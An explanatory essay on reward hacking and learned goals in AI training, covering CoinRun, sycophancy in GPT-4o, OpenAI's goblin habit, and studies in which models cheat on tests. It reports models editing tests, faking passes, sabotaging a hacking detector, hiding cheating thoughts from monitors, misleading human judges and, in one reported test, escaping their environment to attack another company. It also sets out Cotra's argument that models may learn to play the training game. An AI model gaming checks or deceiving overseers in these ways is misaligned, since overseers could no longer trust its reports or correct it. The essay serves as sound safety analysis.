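OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

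The simulated cyclist had ridden in circles for a similar reason. The boat received rewards from the same targets on every lap, whereas a bonus based on potentials would have added up to zero over each lap.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, and anyone watching the boat would have noticed the problem. But human judges can miss things too. In the project that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, people also compared clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. *Learning from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 account, explains that the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges could not see how far away the object was, so the researchers added thick white lines to make depth easier to judge.

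People preferred hand positions that looked like grasping, so the reward model learned to score those positions highly and the learner produced them more often. This didn't require any intention to deceive.

### How quality rises and then falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how far a learner can pursue a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Because asking people to judge every answer would be expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a large reward model in place of the human judge. The researchers called its scores "gold" and trained smaller reward models on its choices between answers. They then selected answers that a smaller model scored highly, or trained a learner to produce them, and scored those answers with the gold model.

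The simplest way to pursue a score is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed the curve:

true quality = d(α − βd)

Quality here means improvement over the starting model, and d is the distance from that model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number α describes how quickly pursuing the score improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. The next table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1, chosen for illustration.

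| Distance d | Gain per unit of distance (α − βd) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks where d = α/(2β), which is 5 here. Quality returns to its starting level at d = α/β, or 10, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had used the reward model. The smaller reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

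For the best of n answers, the distance depends only on n:

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a distance of about 1.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. A distance of 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers. The round figures therefore show the shape of the curve. In the experiments, the smallest reward models reached their peaks much sooner. Answers improved more before declining when the reward model was larger or had learned from more comparisons.

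Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula d(α − β log d). The penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the learner drifted but did not improve its answers at any given distance.

In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to AI models, treats it as established that hacking increases as training optimizes an imperfect score more strongly.

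One partial remedy is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) found that this nearly eliminated the decline when selecting the best of n answers, even when a quarter of the comparisons used in training were wrong. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using several reward models reduces hacking but doesn't end it, because the models often make the same mistakes.

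Gao's experiment is limited by its use of a model as the gold judge. Unlike that model, human judges lose patience and apply their standards inconsistently, and a learner may raise its score by changing what they notice.

### Becoming good at convincing the judge

Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with a standard human-preference reward and did not ask them to mislead anyone. The models either answered questions about a long text or wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right.

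After training, the models got more answers approved by the judges but were hardly more accurate. They had become better at making wrong answers convincing, and the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

On the reading task, trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence and defended wrong answers with consistent arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. An existing method that uses a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted deception did not reliably detect these errors.

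The effect on later training can be large. Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of right answers and at first 40 per cent of wrong ones, giving right answers an edge of 0.40. If the learner becomes more persuasive and the second figure rises by 24 points to 64 per cent, the edge drops to 0.16. Teaching the same lesson then takes about six times as many judgements, since the number needed grows with the square of 1/edge.

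The time limit probably made the judges easier to mislead. They might have caught many more errors with a whole day for each answer. But training depends on judging many answers quickly, so short inspections are more realistic than they sound.

OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days. It described the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

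The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. A thumbs-down is often useful, since it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes that had looked beneficial separately, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of these changes.

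OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The users' reactions in that trial were the same kind of evidence as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so they were unlikely to reveal that those ratings were misleading.

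### When getting caught costs nothing

A program that compares an answer with a key can't be flattered, but it can still reward cheating. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that when only the final answer is checked, cheating is reinforced as strongly as doing the work.

Models that can run code have many ways to cheat. According to the US standards agency NIST, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, saw models modify the tests, get hold of an existing answer used to check their work, and exploit other loopholes in the environment. Another evaluator, Scale AI, caught models searching the internet for the answers to test questions.

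In October 2026 Brad Knox, one of the designers of TAMER, and two co-authors pointed out a simpler flaw in the scoring of a July 2026 OpenAI test, during which AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. In *AI agents are going rogue*, the journalists Beatrice Nolan and Wen Shao (2026) report their argument that an agent stuck on a question earned no more for admitting it than for trying to cheat and failing, so cheating carried no risk. Knox thought this was probably one of several causes.

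A short calculation shows how much a penalty would change. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and detected cheating earns −c. If cheating goes unnoticed with probability p, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Honest failure earns 0, so on a task the learner can't do, cheating pays when this is above 0:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Cheating pays if its chance of going unnoticed exceeds |
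|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Without a penalty, cheating increases the learner's expected reward even if the teacher catches it 999 times out of 1,000. If the penalty equals the reward for success, catching at least half of the cheating is enough to remove the incentive.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at an impossible problem, seven of them honest, and cheats on the eighth. If the cheating goes unnoticed, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, as any lone success would. If the grader catches it and gives it 0, all eight attempts have the same score and the model learns nothing. So on impossible problems, this scoring sometimes pushes the model towards cheating and never away from it. If the grader gives the detected cheat −1 instead of 0, its advantage is −2.65 and each honest failure gets +0.38.

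The temptation is smaller when the learner has a real chance of success. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability h, cheating must earn more than h, and the threshold becomes:

p > (h + c) / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for being caught, cheating on an impossible task has a higher expected reward than honest work if the chance of going unnoticed is above 50 per cent. If honest work succeeds 60 per cent of the time, that chance must be above 80 per cent. This fits an observation in Rogero that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

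A teacher could also give a small reward for admitting failure. If the reward is 0.2, that value replaces h in the formula, and the threshold on an impossible task rises from 50 to 60 per cent. But a learner with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem would then earn more by giving up, so it would stop practising the hard problems that could have extended its abilities.

A very large penalty is suitable only when the detector is accurate, because honest answers that it wrongly flags receive the penalty too. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest right answers. With a penalty of 9, honest right answers receive 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 on average, which is half of what they should receive.

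The calculation describes incentives in training, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and a test score doesn't change a model. Knox's argument can help explain what the agents did only if earlier training had used similar scoring, or if the agents were already inclined to seek a high score and understood how this test awarded it.

### Whether cheating leads to other misconduct

If learning to cheat on programming tests also changed how a model behaves elsewhere, that would be much more worrying than the cheating itself. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). "Emergent misalignment" means broad misconduct that appears after training on something narrow.

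Researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, while signalling that they had all passed. The documents alone did not make the model behave worse. But once it cheated in more than about 2 per cent of its attempts, its scores rose on all six tests of misconduct.

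The researchers tested for behaviour that the training had never rewarded. When they asked the model to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of cases. An otherwise similar run that penalised hacking showed no such rise, which suggests that programming practice in general was not the cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. According to Nolan and Shao, the researchers again trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and then gave it new tasks. The model became more willing to break rules to get a good grade, and in one simulated cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to obtain an answer key.

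Other experiments show that cheating readily spreads to similar tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model that learned by imitation to hack on tasks where this did minor harm. Its rate of successful hacking rose from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where hacking did serious harm. Training only on tasks without supervision also raised the rate of hacking that required evading supervision, from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes transfer easier.

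*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four more varied games, each with a built-in weakness. In one, the model could raise its score by overstating its confidence in its answers, and in another by editing an exposed score. Models often found these tricks without prompting. The tricks carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but a second model could acquire them by learning to imitate the first.

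The evidence for a change in the model's whole character is mixed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. In many cases the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A reward carries too little information to have specified this behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have strengthened a pattern already present in the model, much as random rewards seem to have brought out Qwen's mathematical ability.

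But when they examined a model that had hacked on real programming tasks, they found no such broad malice, though it did deceive and sabotage supervision more often. The difference could arise because deliberately giving someone bad medical advice is plainly harmful in almost any text a model has read, whereas getting round a badly written test may be closer to ordinary mischief. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation.

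In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger asked whether a good character would protect a model. They taught a written constitution of five rules to gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. One rule was never to game an evaluation. The model first learned from documents about the rules, then imitated answers that followed them, and finally received rewards from an AI judge for following them. The researchers then trained it on programming tasks with loopholes that let it cheat.

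The study measured cheating with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass these tests, so every pass counts as a hack. On one set of these tasks, the reward raised the original model's hacking rate from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with character training also learned to hack. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of the training, with rewards for good answers, made no difference.

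The character training still had some effect elsewhere. These models hacked about half as often as the original on short text tasks that looked quite unlike the programming tasks. Severe misconduct on unrelated questions stayed near zero for all the models, although they took harmful actions slightly more often in a simulated workplace.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent after 60 steps of training. The character-trained models reached 60 per cent in the same number of steps and caught up by the end of training. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they reasoned in writing that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before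 only 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

The character-trained models, then, still remembered their rules but had learned to interpret them so that they did not apply. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference. The experiments used one model of one size, and every programming task in the training allowed cheating, which is harsher than normal training would be.

The models' starting points may explain some of the disagreement with Anthropic's 2025 result. MacDiarmid's model came from pretraining, while OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to behave safely. Wang and colleagues likewise found that bad rewards caused less broad misconduct in a safety-trained model than in one without that training. Given these experiments, a model rewarded for cheating will very likely cheat on similar tasks, and will quite likely become more deceptive about it. Whether it turns against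 people more generally seems to depend on what the model was like before this training.

### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaw, as the researchers did by drawing lines around the simulated hand. This becomes difficult at the scale of current training. Financiarul, retelling Nolan and Shao's article, reports that companies run tens of thousands of exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that checking every exercise for unintended solutions had become harder and more laborious.

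Developers also cannot count on noticing a flaw from its effects. In the games with built-in weaknesses, ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed level or improved while the model learned to cheat.

Penalties work well when the detector catches cheating reliably. In Anthropic's 2025 study, a penalty for hacking kept both the cheating and the wider misconduct down. But a penalty also rewards any form of cheating that the detector misses. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating mostly taught it to hide them. In the calculation above, this training raised p, the chance of going unnoticed, when the aim was to make cheating unprofitable.

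Character training may have a similar side effect. Khursheed and colleagues found that AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks on one of their two sets of programming tasks, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

A stranger remedy is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues, who called this inoculation prompting, changed one line of the instructions to present hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of its attempts, but its misconduct on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

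Their explanation is that the model's training text connects cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens the pattern of someone who breaks rules. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is a form of obedience, so the reward strengthens nothing worse than obedience.

The permission apparently has to be present when the model cheats. Khursheed and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a model documents describing hacking as acceptable. The documents did not prevent the wider misconduct once the model had actually learned to hack.

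Inoculation also does not stop the model from cheating. The model still gets little practice at solving the tasks honestly, so it ends up less competent at them, even if the cheating does not harm its character. Anthropic has recommended the method as a backup defence against loopholes that developers fail to find.

Developers can also try to correct the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress misconduct in a model that had become malicious through imitating insecure code. But cheating learned through reward may be harder to remove. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that, in several cases, tricks learned by reinforcement lasted longer than the same tricks learned by imitation. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their hacking model ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved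 well in conversations but continued to misbehave on longer tasks with tools.

### How often current models cheat

Estimates of cheating depend on how cheating is defined and who or what checks for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a model cheats when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses another AI model to search for such cases and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds, since that model may miss some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's results on cybersecurity tests. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including its safety training, strongly affect how it cheats, and that raw ability is only part of the explanation.

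In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The lowest rates in its announcement were between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, all for models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Gray Swan, 2026). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* list rates for individual models.

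| Model | Developer | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they support AISI's view that training matters. The exact figures deserve less weight because the test has only 25 scenarios, and a different selection could change both the rates and their order. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI companies, though it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

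A low rate could also mean that a model recognises when it is being tested. Financiarul cites an outside evaluation of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, in which the model's written reasoning identified the situation as a test in roughly 41 to 51 per cent of cases. This makes a clean record in a test weaker evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it recognised the test.

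The economist Daron Acemoglu believes that cheating is a symptom of a wider problem. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, he argues that companies optimise their models for narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Each round of training adjusts the whole network to suit another measure, and he suspects that this distorts the model's abilities unpredictably. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

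Some of the evidence on transfer supports Acemoglu. Practice on the number game Countdown made a model worse at programming, and mathematics training made two models less accurate at following instructions. But learning to cheat does not seem to damage a model's abilities much. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to cheat scored only slightly lower than before on scientific knowledge and following instructions. A model can apparently keep a good engine while its brakes get worse. This fits Acemoglu's comparison better than his prediction that such models will become increasingly likely to malfunction and collapse.

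Acemoglu recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and separate applications for fields such as law, each with its own carefully chosen measure. Narrow applications would limit the harm from a bad habit, because a legal assistant that learns to pad its answers would not be used in a hospital. But they would not prevent the habit from forming. The boat-racing program had one task and one simple score, and it still learned to go round in circles during the race.

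## Interests the teacher did not mean to teach

The racing boat circled because circling scored more points than racing. But a learner can also pick up an unwanted interest from a flawless reward, because the same rewarded behaviour can serve different aims.

Suppose a chef with excellent taste approves only good sauces, and every good sauce that month contains butter from a yellow dish. The apprentice may come to aim at good flavour, at butter, or at whatever is in the yellow dish. All three aims produce the same sauces, so further approval can't show which one the apprentice has learned. The chef finds out only when somebody moves the butter to a blue dish, or a diner orders a sauce that butter would spoil.

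The learning rules described earlier also can't select between two policies that act alike in every situation that occurs in training, because both earn identical rewards. The learner ends up with whichever policy is easier to learn or closer to what it already did.

### Tokens, pigeons and prizes

The psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave them a grape for each chip. In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), he reported that they would then lift a weighted handle to earn chips, working nearly as hard as they did for grapes. In *Food-Tokens as Incentives for Learning by Chimpanzees* (1937), John Cowles showed that chimpanzees could also learn new tasks when each correct choice earned only a chip, which they exchanged for food later.

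Psychologists call a token, such as a chip, a conditioned reinforcer when it works as a reward because of what it has led to. Temporal-difference learning produces the same effect, since states that come before a reward gain value of their own.

A chimpanzee that collects chips may seem to want the chips themselves, but collecting them is also how it gets grapes. The two aims lead to different behaviour when a chip can't be exchanged for anything. Wolfe offered his chimpanzees brass tokens that had no value in the machine, and they came to prefer the chips that could be exchanged for grapes. In general, a conditioned reinforcer loses its power once the original reward stops following it. The chimpanzees' interest in chips is real, but it depends on the grapes, so they will soon stop working for chips if the trainer stops exchanging them.

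An animal can also form a habit around a reward that its behaviour did not cause. For *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a food hopper appeared at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. After Skinner stopped the food for one bird, it repeated its routine more than 10,000 times before giving up.

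Skinner's explanation was that a bird happened to be turning when the food arrived, so it turned more often, which made it more likely to be turning the next time food came. The policy-gradient rule can also reinforce an action by accident if it has no baseline. Suppose a learner with three equally likely actions receives a reward of +1 whatever it does. If it happens to choose the same action three times in a row, the probability of that action rises to 0.80, as in the COACH example, although the other two would have brought the same reward. Subtracting the average reward prevents this.

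John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded the birds' movements more closely. In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), they described two kinds of behaviour. Soon after a meal, the birds turned or paced in ways that differed from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, most of them began to peck. Accident can't easily explain why so many birds settled on the same movement. Also, early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when a meal arrived, and were not pecking. Pecking replaced this behaviour later.

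Pigeons eat by pecking, so under the later interpretation the experiment resembles the instinctive drift that the Brelands saw in their pigs. The birds learned from the timing of the food when to expect a meal, and much of how they responded was instinctive. Skinner's mechanism may still have contributed to the more individual routines.

Rewards can also weaken an interest that the learner already had. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied this in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and asked each to draw some pictures. One group knew beforehand that they would receive a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Another group received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third received nothing. One or two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out during free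 play and the researchers watched from behind a one-way mirror.

| Group | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected the certificate | 8.6% |
| Received it as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Received nothing | 16.7% |

In the later session, with pens and no prize, the children who had drawn for a promised prize drew about half as much as the others. Judges who didn't know which group each child was in had also rated this group's earlier pictures as poorer. All the children had drawn willingly in the first session, so the difference in how much they drew could be seen only in the later one.

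The certificate itself can't have reduced the children's interest in drawing, because those who got it as a surprise stayed interested. Lepper and colleagues suggested that a child who draws to win a prize concludes that the prize is the reason for drawing. The policy-gradient rule has no step where the learner explains its own behaviour to itself, so this result doesn't apply directly to machines.

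Psychologists have argued for decades about how common the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* and found no general loss of interest after rewards. Interest did fall when people expected a tangible reward merely for taking part. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that this analysis mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. Their own *Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999) covered 128 experiments and found that rewards for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewards for doing well reduced it by 0.28, and praise increased it by 0.33.

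Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2001) that rewards increase interest in dull tasks, and that rewards tied to how well someone performs need not reduce interest in enjoyable ones. Both sides therefore accept the nursery-school result, in which children who already liked an activity expected a prize just for doing it. They disagree mainly about rewards for good work, the kind teachers most often give.

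### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The program received a reward only for reaching the coin, and it became good at the game.

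The researchers then placed the coin at random in spots the program could reach. The program often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles, so it had kept its skill while pursuing something other than the coin. In every level it had practised, running right had worked as well as going for the coin. This was not reward hacking, because the reward was correct and the program had earned it legitimately.

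A program that runs right will pick up some coins by chance, so its behaviour is easy to misread as an interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, describes a program trained on 100,000 levels that got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels when the coin had moved. A script that ignored its surroundings and only moved and jumped to the right got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time. The study suggests that the trained program's small lead may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained program kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

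Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often their program would have missed the coin if it had been invisible. The program missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. It may therefore have had a weak interest in the coin alongside a much stronger one in going right.

In another case from the same paper, neither interest is obviously wrong. A simulated mouse learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. The training had never separated colour from shape, so either choice was consistent with the mouse's past rewards, and only the teacher's unstated intention made one of them correct.

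Varying the coin's position gives the reward something to work with. Suppose the coin lies at the right-hand end in most training levels and somewhere random in a fraction ε of them. A program that seeks the coin always gets it. A program that only runs right gets it in every ordinary level and in about 55 per cent of the random ones. The coin-seeker's advantage in average reward is then:

ε × (1 − 0.55) = 0.45ε

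If the coin never moves, ε is 0 and the coin-seeker has no advantage. If it moves in 2 per cent of levels, the coin-seeker gains about nine extra coins per thousand levels. That difference is small, but it always favours the coin-seeker, and training runs over many thousands of levels.

Langosco and colleagues trained several programs, varying how often the coin's position changed, and found, as expected, that programs missed fewer coins when the position had changed more often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a program trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in it. Because running to the wall sometimes meant missing the coin, the program had to learn to look for it, which also worked in the rest of the level.

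The remedy depends on the teacher noticing that the coin is always on the right. A person can see this at once in a game with one coin, but a language model's training contains countless such regularities, and nobody has a list of them.

### How the goblins spread

The models behind ChatGPT began to mention goblins because of a pattern that nobody had noticed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

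This didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personality styles in ChatGPT. For this style, OpenAI instructed the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per reply in the Nerdy style as elsewhere.

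The instructions could explain some of this, since a playful writer may well mention goblins. To look for a cause in the training, OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers to the same task that did and did not mention the creatures. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. It did so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, whereas a reward unaffected by the creatures would have done so in about half.

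OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet during training, the creatures became more common in other answers by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that when practice multiplies the odds of a behaviour by k in one situation, it multiplies them by k^c in a new one. For a rare word, growth by the same proportion in both situations means c is about 1, so the model had learned almost nothing about keeping goblins to the Nerdy style.

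OpenAI thinks that a loop then strengthened the habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin.
3. The model writes goblins more often in later training.
4. OpenAI picks some of the model's own answers as examples for it, or a later model, to imitate.
5. Imitation makes the goblins more common again, and the next set of answers contains more of them.

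The learning rules already described are enough to explain the first three steps. A high score for a whole answer raises the probability of every token in it, so rewarding a playful tone also makes the word "goblin" more likely if the answer contains it. The fourth step removes the link to the Nerdy style, because a model that imitates an answer learns its wording even if the original instructions are no longer there. If each round made the word 50% more common, five rounds would make it nearly eight times as common.

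When OpenAI searched the imitation data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that discourages mentioning them, which suppresses the habit there but doesn't remove the model's tendency. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

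Goblins are clearly a learned interest, since the model produced them even where no reward called for them. They differ from the superstitions of Skinner's pigeons, which got food whatever they did, because OpenAI's reward did favour the creatures, if the audit is right. The teacher slightly misspecified the reward for one style, and the model carried the resulting habit into its other writing.

OpenAI is the only source for nearly all of this. It did not say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the creature answers scored, and a rise of 175 per cent means little unless we know how rare the word was before. It also did not report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the best test of the cause. Because it removed the personality, the reward and the examples at about the same time, it is hard to tell from later models which mattered most.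 Still, the account has some credibility because outsiders had noticed the creatures independently and the explanation reflects badly on OpenAI's training.

The case was also unusually easy to detect because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count. A slight tendency to agree with users or to sound more certain than the evidence allows could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not reveal it.

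### Can the grade itself become the goal?

Whatever the task, training by reward favours the answer that the grader scores highly. A learner could therefore pick up an interest in the grade itself, like the apprentice who studies the chef's face.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that ordinary training would push a capable model in this direction. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide variety of tasks, largely by human feedback. Alex becomes good at planning and at understanding the world, including how Magma's engineers and raters judge its work. Cotra compared Alex to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks for an essay.

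Alex can then try to do either what its teachers intend or what they will reward. Cotra calls the second policy "playing the training game". The two policies usually lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when the raters hold a false belief, miss a hidden downside or respond to charm. Cotra gives the example of the medieval Church training Alex. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet.

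A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that every task pays 1 for the answer the grader prefers, and that in a fraction e of tasks this isn't the answer the teacher really wants. A learner that always does what the teacher wants earns 1 − e on average. A learner that tries to predict the grader, and gets it wrong in a fraction m of tasks, earns 1 − m. Predicting the grader therefore pays better when:

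m < e

When the learner is weak, m is large and the honest policy earns more reward, but m falls as the learner becomes more capable. Better graders reduce e, but Cotra doubts that developers can reduce it to zero when the model understands many things that its raters don't. Even if they could, the two policies would only earn the same reward. An honest policy never earns more than one that predicts the grade perfectly, so reward alone gives no reason to expect honesty.

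This is also why the remedy that worked in CoinRun may fail here. Moving the coin lowers the score of a program that just runs right. But if a teacher adds tasks that reward honesty, a learner that aims for high grades will be honest in those tasks and earn full marks. Cotra considers several standard precautions, such as more careful raters and tests designed to tempt the model, and concludes that each changes which behaviour earns high grades but doesn't stop the model from aiming for them.

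Cotra called the exact scenario very unlikely and did not present Alex as a forecast. She assumed that the company would race to build the most powerful model it could and take only basic precautions. Her further argument, that such a model would eventually try to seize control of its rewards, requires several more steps, and the narrower claim about grades can be right even if those steps are wrong.

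Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that same year to the idea that a learner trained by reward will want reward. In the kind of training he was discussing, the learner never sees the reward, which is a number the training program uses to adjust the network. The adjustment strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. Training strengthens thoughts about the reward button only if the robot was already having them when it acted.

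Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for high reward must produce a learner that seeks reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that regularly comes with it, such as clean floors. In effect, this extends the coin example to reward itself, which is only one of the many things a learner might come to pursue.

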